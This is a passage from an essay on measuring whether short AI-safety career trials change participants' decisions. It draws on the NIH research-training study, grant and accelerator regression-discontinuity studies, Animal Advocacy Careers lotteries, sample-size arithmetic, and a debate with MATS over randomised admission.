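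The NIH did not choose people at random, and the draft lottery did not provide a way around this. The government assigned draft numbers by birth date, and 1,898 of the applicants had one. If having a called number had made men more likely to attend the NIH, researchers could have compared men whose numbers were called with those whose numbers were not, almost as in an experiment. But it did not predict attendance, probably because most of the men had been able to postpone service as students.

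The result therefore depends on the assumption that interviewers could not spot future researchers in ways the records don't capture. Some evidence supports this assumption. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place largely because his interviewer's wife had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. In 1979, Texas legislators forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and those students did about as well as their classmates. Azoulay and colleagues also calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter far more than the measured ones to explain the gap in research output.

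On the other hand, attendees had applied to an average of 3.9 NIH institutes and the others to 2.9, so attendees may have been keener on research. Interviewers can notice keenness more easily than talent. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller than 17 points, but it is hard to believe it is zero.

Many of the doctors who did not get a place did research training elsewhere, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall. The study therefore compares an intense placement at a leading institution with whatever research training doctors could get otherwise, not with never trying research.

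### How much exposure is needed

In the NIH data, doctors who stayed for two years were about 15 percentage points more likely than non-attendees to enter research, and those who stayed for three or more were about 23 points more likely. The 12 who left within a year had careers much like those of non-attendees, but that is too few people to support a conclusion. As with Hernandez's students, people who were enjoying the work, or whose supervisors thought well of them, were more likely to stay, which could explain the larger differences for longer stays. It could also explain why Russell found that longer placements went with more positive outcomes.

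Long exposure to research does not always make people want to continue in it. *The National Longitudinal Study of Young Life Scientists* followed biomedical doctoral students, of whom 42 intended to go into academic research at the start and 39 at graduation. Of those 39, 19 had shown little or no such intention at the start, and only 11 had held it throughout. By subtraction, about 22 of the original 42 had moved away from academic research. Someone who likes a four-week trial might therefore still change their mind after several years, even with a supervisor and a project of their own.

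The effects of mentoring and length are also hard to separate, because the longest placements generally included mentoring. In their review *Undergraduate research experiences*, Linn, Palmer and colleagues (2015) concluded that individual mentoring is an effective way to improve what students learn, though learning more doesn't necessarily help them choose a career.

None of these studies assigned people at random to a short or a long placement. The surveys of short placements mostly asked students about their plans soon afterwards, while the NIH study recorded the jobs people took. Some of the apparent advantage of long placements may come from this difference in method. A fairer test would compare people just above and just below an admission cutoff, as some studies of grants and business accelerators do.

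How much exposure someone needs also depends on its purpose. Turning someone who was not heading for research into a researcher probably takes hundreds of hours, and perhaps years, because they need skills, contacts and confidence as well as a liking for the work. Deciding whether to take the next step should take less time. Lopatto's students had only a summer, yet nearly half of those who arrived without a plan for further study left with one. No study here tested anything as short as four weeks for this purpose, so the minimum is unknown.

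### Applying this to a four-week alignment trial

The finding that people with a plan rarely drop it probably carries over best to AI safety trials. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Organisers can also copy the better measurement methods by recording participants' plans before the trial starts and asking about supervisors separately from the work.

Age is one reason. An undergraduate who drops the idea of a doctorate has usually given up very little, while a 35-year-old engineer with a family may need far stronger evidence before changing direction. The NIH doctors are a closer match for the engineer, since they had already trained for a well-paid profession and could return to it. But nearly all of them spent at least two years on research. At 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, two years is 4,000 hours, 25 times as many as a full-time month. Hallgren's four-week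 trial therefore can't be expected to produce an effect of 17 percentage points.

The doctors also had strong reasons to attend even if they doubted that research was for them, because they served as commissioned officers and met their military obligation without going to war. A trial that offers no pay or other reward will tend to attract people who already like the idea of alignment research, so organisers would have to look harder for undecided people than the NIH did.

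Prestige may explain part of the NIH result. Attendees left with a respected name on their CVs and contacts among the country's leading medical researchers. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that status explains the whole result, because a third year should add little to a doctor's reputation, yet those who stayed for it did better still. Still, a private four-week trial offers no famous name and few contacts, so it would lose any part of the effect that came from them.

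The job market is different too. The number of faculty members at American medical schools more than doubled between 1975 and 2005, so a doctor who found they liked research had a good chance of being paid to do it. In AI safety, hundreds of people apply for a few dozen training places, so someone can finish a trial, be sure they want to do the work and still fail to find a job. An organiser who counts only jobs would wrongly conclude that the trial had no effect on that person. A decision against the field is easier to act on, because people can stay where they are without a job offer.

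## Measuring whether a trial changed anyone's choice

An organiser should decide what counts as a result before choosing a study method. For a career trial, the main outcome should be a changed decision, in either direction. Someone who planned to apply for alignment jobs and drops the idea counts as much as someone who planned to stay in accounting and starts applying.

### What to record, and when

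Before the trial, each person writes down, as a baseline, what they will do over the next year if they do not get a place. The organiser then asks at 6 months and at 18 months what the person is doing and what they have decided. By 6 months, the enthusiasm people felt on the last day has had time to fade, and many will have either sent applications or stopped thinking about alignment work. By 18 months, some will have found a job and found out whether they like it.

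Someone who does not know who took part should compare the answers with the baseline, using rules like these:

| Plan before the trial | Position at follow-up | Record as |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for AI safety jobs | Has ruled them out and can say why | Changed, decided against |
| Stay in present career | Applying for AI safety jobs, no offer yet | Changed, decided for |
| Apply for research engineer jobs | Applying for governance jobs | Changed, different role |
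| Apply for AI safety jobs | Has not applied because of a busy year | Unchanged, delayed |

The organiser needs the last row to avoid counting drift as a decision, and the second row to record decisions that a bad job market would otherwise hide.

A trial can change people's decisions without improving them. If facilitators told people at random that they were suited or unsuited to the work, many would change their decisions. The 18-month survey should therefore also include a question about whether people would make the same choice again. If a third of those who decided against the field at 6 months are applying for jobs in it a year later, the trial probably misled some of them.

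### Why a placement rate fails

The hypothetical trial described earlier shows how misleading a placement rate can be. Suppose 100 people take it, each with a 40% chance of suiting the work. Without the trial, all of them would switch careers, because switching looks slightly better than staying. With it, 50 get a negative result and stay. The trial halves the placement rate, even though it is worth 17.2 units to each person.

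Now suppose 100 people each start at 20%. None would switch without the trial and 40 would switch with it, so the placement rate rises from 0% to 40%. But the trial is worth only 1.6 units to each person, because even after a positive result switching is barely better than staying. An organiser who judged the trials by placements would close the first and expand the second.

### Asking participants

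A before-and-after survey is the weakest design, though it needs only two or three forms and some follow-up with people who do not reply. It cannot separate the effect of the trial from the effect of anything else that happened in the meantime, such as a layoff or a frightening news story about AI. Undecided people also tend to settle on something eventually, so many of them would have changed their plans without the trial.

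Asking participants what they would have done without the trial adds one question, but leaves them to separate the trial's effect from those other influences. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022), a non-profit that helps people find work in animal charities, uses interviews with alumni to produce a score. One point is roughly the benefit of one extra top candidate taking an average job at an effective animal charity. The organisation estimated that its online course had earned five points from the people it knew had found relevant paid jobs. The score is better than a raw count of jobs, but it still relies on participants' guesses and gives no points when someone sensibly decides against a job.

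People can also sincerely value a programme that failed at its purpose. A guest article on NextBillion describes an advice service for farmers whose users were more often enthusiastic than critical. An evaluation that included a randomised trial found that the service had failed in its main aim of teaching them good farming practices. Participants in a career trial may likewise be grateful for a month that did not affect their decision.

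### Matched comparisons and near-miss applicants

A matched comparison needs a group of similar people who did not take part, with the same information about both groups from before the trial. The most important thing to match is what people were already planning to do. The remaining bias comes from whatever led some people to apply and others not to.

Using near-miss applicants as a comparison group partly solves this, because they applied too. The simplest version compares everyone admitted with the highest-scoring applicants who were rejected. It requires the old application scores and a way to find out what people did next, such as a survey or public profiles. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced hundreds of fellows through LinkedIn, although a profile will rarely show that someone considered a field and decided against it.

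The comparison still favours the programme because the admitted group includes the strongest applicants. It also measures the effect of a place against whatever near-miss applicants did instead, which may have been another bootcamp.

Organisers cannot simply reuse applicants' scores to study their careers, because applicants provided their information for a selection decision. The evaluation specialist who audited 17 programmes in 2026 and found no comparison groups said that organisers need either fresh consent or a documented assessment that their interest in the research is legitimate. They should also replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals. In future rounds, a checkbox on the application form would be enough to get consent.

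### Regression discontinuity

Regression discontinuity uses application scores to account for the difference in strength between admitted and rejected applicants. The organiser plots the outcome against the application score, fits a line on each side of the admission cutoff, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. If selectors cannot distinguish an applicant who just got in from one who just missed, the gap shows the effect of getting in.

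*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) is a good model. It studied Dutch grants for researchers with recent doctorates. In each competition, the funder gave grants strictly to the applicants with the highest scores. The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers across many competitions.

| Later outcome | Just above the cutoff | Just below |
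|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Applicants with neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list did not differ significantly in their chances of a later grant, so the gap at the cutoff is unlikely to reflect ability. Winning also produced no jump in publications or citations.

Part of the gap arose because people who narrowly lost were less likely to apply for a later grant. Among those who did apply, about 44% of the narrow winners succeeded (26 ÷ 59), against 25% of the narrow losers (10 ÷ 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a later grant, so the missing applications explain about 5 of the 16 percentage points. Lowering the winners' application rate to match the losers' instead gives about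 8 points.

Rejection from a career trial can also change people's plans. A near-miss applicant may take it as a sign that they are unsuited to alignment work and give up. In the study, the trial would then appear to have caused a difference that came from the rejection. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, and the organiser of a trial could do the same.

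The Dutch result may also be unusually large. Researchers later repeated the analysis with data from six funders in Europe and North America, most of whose programmes had no strict cutoff. Overall, 26% of successful early-career applicants won later funding, compared with 15% of unsuccessful ones. Close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the people selected and those rejected, so comparing a whole cohort with all rejected applicants can overstate a programme's effect.

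#### When selectors break their own rule

Many AI safety programmes do not admit people strictly by score. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, faced the same problem with Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gives young companies about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. Outside judges scored the 3,258 applicants, and the programme normally took the top 100 in each round. But some selected companies declined, and officials favoured certain kinds of company, so ranking above the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. After allowing for rank, the researchers estimated the jump in companies' results at the cutoff, then scaled it up because ranking above the cutoff changed participation for only some companies.

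The programme had a second, informal cutoff. Participants competed for places in a school that offered monthly guidance and introductions, and staff generally turned down anyone who scored below 3.6 in a pitching contest. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found that the school, money and desks together made companies more likely to raise further funds, but found no evidence that the money and desks alone did. An organiser could use the same approach to test whether the tasks in a career trial help by themselves or only with a facilitator.

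The researchers also had trouble finding out what happened to people. Only 9% of applicants answered their survey, while 72% of participants answered a later one that the accelerator sent. The researchers also searched sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn, where they could look for every applicant. A career trial needs answers about decisions as well as jobs, so its organiser should get applicants to agree to follow-up surveys before anyone knows who has a place.

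The scores must also mean the same thing for every application. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, the summer 2026 round was the first in which MATS reviewed applications centrally. Earlier rounds had a separate review for each research stream, so they had no single cutoff. One commenter on the audit, who had managed technical hiring in industry, described a panel whose final score had hidden its members' different ideas of a strong candidate. Comparing two reviewers' scores for the same application would reveal such disagreement.

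A person who has rated applicants to ML4Good said that the bootcamp may admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, rather than filling a set number of places, so its cutoff is not arbitrary. The method can still work with a fixed standard, provided that staff do not change borderline scores to admit applicants they favour. The same person expected the 15th and 16th candidates to differ little.

### Lotteries and waiting lists

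A lottery almost completely removes the problem of selection. The organiser first excludes people who cannot attempt the tasks or have already made their decision, then picks participants at random from the remaining applicants. A lottery needs more suitable applicants than places, and an application form that explains the draw.

Animal Advocacy Careers has come closest to doing this. It randomly divided the applicants for two services and published its analysis plans in advance, as *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes. It invited 161 of 321 applicants to an online course lasting about nine weeks, and 68 of 134 to a one-hour advising call. Six months after they applied, it asked all the applicants about their attitudes, career plans and other changes.

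Animal Advocacy Careers saw tentative signs that both services had helped, though not by changing attitudes. But people in the control groups were less likely to complete the second survey, and those who did may have been unusually keen or unusually settled. Randomising at the start cannot correct for this. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods, the effects were of similar size but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up people's jobs on LinkedIn, which does not depend on who replies, and found the results promising. However, it checked only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which is early for a career change.

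One commenter suggested paying people fairly large rewards to answer, so that nearly everyone does, and having an outsider rate their careers without knowing which group they were in. A career trial could do both.

Organisers also lose participants when they run a lottery. *Animal Advocacy Careers 2021 plans and 2020 review* says that the organisation would not again assign half its applicants to receive nothing. A waiting list is easier to accept because everyone gets a place, with half the applicants starting now and half after the 6-month survey. But by 18 months both groups have taken the trial, so it is no longer possible to compare people who took it with people who didn't. People who know that a place is coming may also put off their decision until then, which would make the trial look more effective than it is. An organiser who needs the 18-month result should use a lottery without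 a waiting list.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 50% of applicants would change their decision within 18 months without the trial, and 65% would with it. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the trial has no effect. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. This gives

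7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 167.

| Share who change their decision, without and with the trial | People per group | Cohorts of 26 in the trial group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 15 |
| 50% and 65% | 167 | 7 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 4 |
| 50% and 84% | 26 | 1 |

One cohort the size of ARENA 8.0, compared with 26 other people, could reliably detect only a gap of about 34 points or more. Few month-long programmes are likely to have such a large effect. If a study this small finds no significant difference, the organiser has learned very little and should not announce that the trial failed. It is better to publish the range of effects consistent with the data.

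Real studies need more people than the table shows. If only 80% reply, the organiser needs to start with 209 people per group instead of 167. The study also needs more people if some of those offered a place don't use it, because they dilute the effect. In the Animal Advocacy Careers study, 120 of the 161 people invited to the course completed at least a tenth of it. If a quarter of those offered a trial don't take it up, a 15-point effect among the rest shrinks to about 11 points across the group, and the study needs about 300 people per group.

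Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it estimates the outcome at the cutoff and people further away provide less information about that point. If scores are spread evenly on both sides and the analysis fits a straight line to each side, the study needs about four times as many people as a lottery, or nearly 670 on each side. MATS made 120 offers in its summer 2026 round, so it would need six rounds of that size. If selectors often ignore the cutoff, the study needs more people than a small programme could recruit. At Start-Up Chile's first cutoff, for example, crossing the cutoff changed participation for only one person in six, which makes the measured difference in outcomes a sixth as large and the required sample 36 times as large.

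Single programmes can rarely do this, so it makes sense for several to pool their data. ARENA's last four rounds had 110 finishers in total, enough to detect a gap of about 18 points against a comparison group of the same size. Three or four programmes together could reach 167 within a year or so, if they asked the same questions at the same times. But the pooled result would be an average, so it could hide the fact that one programme helps people decide and another does not.

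### The argument over randomising

The 2026 audit started an argument about whether AI safety programmes should do any of this. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that several people who run fellowships strongly want to know how much difference their programme makes. The auditor proposed looking back at applicants who narrowly missed selection, using regression discontinuity if enough programmes pooled their data. A commenter with a background in global health wanted to go further and have MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round.

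Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to randomising admission. He said that mentors choose the fellows and staff only help them. The mentors are volunteers, they are scarcer than good fellows, and the best of them want to work only with the best people, so MATS cannot make them accept someone chosen by lottery. He also expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) within a few years, and thinks even a slightly weaker cohort could do lasting harm by wasting top mentors' time. He added that the results he cares about most, such as new organisations and important research, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear after the fellowship.

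The commenter replied that global health studies often follow people for three to five years, and that a randomised round would show how a programme helps as well as whether it does. MATS might find, for example, that its fellows get more jobs but not better ones. Kidd doubted that learning this would justify a randomised round, though he was open to quicker measures, such as a panel of experts judging fellows' final research.

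The auditor thought that Kidd's urgency was a reason to look back at past rounds. A retrospective study would not require programmes to randomise anything, ask mentors to take unwanted fellows, or weaken a cohort. This seems right, and Kidd's objections do not really apply to it. The advocate of randomising agreed that programmes should do such a study, but warned that the results are easy to manipulate. An organisation could analyse its own records in private and share the results only if it liked them. Publishing the outcome definitions and analysis plan beforehand would make this harder.

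People also disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. One commenter argued that if a programme has many good applicants, the order among the top ones is mostly noise, so a lottery announced in advance is no less fair than a ranking. Another thought it would still feel unfair to be the best applicant and lose the draw.

An average can also miss the few people who matter most. One commenter imagined a cohort of 60 in which one person contributes about half the impact. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff would leave that person out, since they were never close to rejection. The auditor accepted that such a study measures the effect only on borderline applicants, which helps a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60 but not whether it should exist. A lottery would include exceptional people, but with only one in 60, the result would depend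 on which group that person was assigned to.

These reasons not to randomise are strong for MATS but weak for a four-week career trial, where no mentor commits three months to anyone and the first useful outcome comes after six months. The trial also measures one decision per person, so a future star researcher counts no more than anyone else.

### Whether someone else would have filled the job

None of these designs, not even a lottery, shows whether employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good, which matters mainly to funders.

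Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new hire does work worth 100 units a year and the runner-up would have done work worth 90. The employer gains 10 units a year, not 100. The gain to the whole field also depends on what both people would have done otherwise. The field's gain stays at 10 if the runner-up leaves AI safety, but is much larger if they take another safety job that would have stayed empty.

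The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was a finalist and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. Data on how long vacancies stay open and how often employers re-advertise them would also help show which roles are hard to fill. Another commenter argued that many AI safety jobs do not exist until fellows finish their programmes, so past hiring is a poor guide. Someone who founds an organisation has no runner-up, and may create jobs for several other people.

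The same reasoning applies to people who decide against the field. If a trial wrongly puts off a capable junior researcher and the runner-up is nearly as good, the field loses little, although the person may have missed a career they would have enjoyed. The loss is greater if a trial wrongly puts off an experienced manager whom nobody can replace. An organiser who expects such applicants should look especially carefully at why any of them decide against the work.
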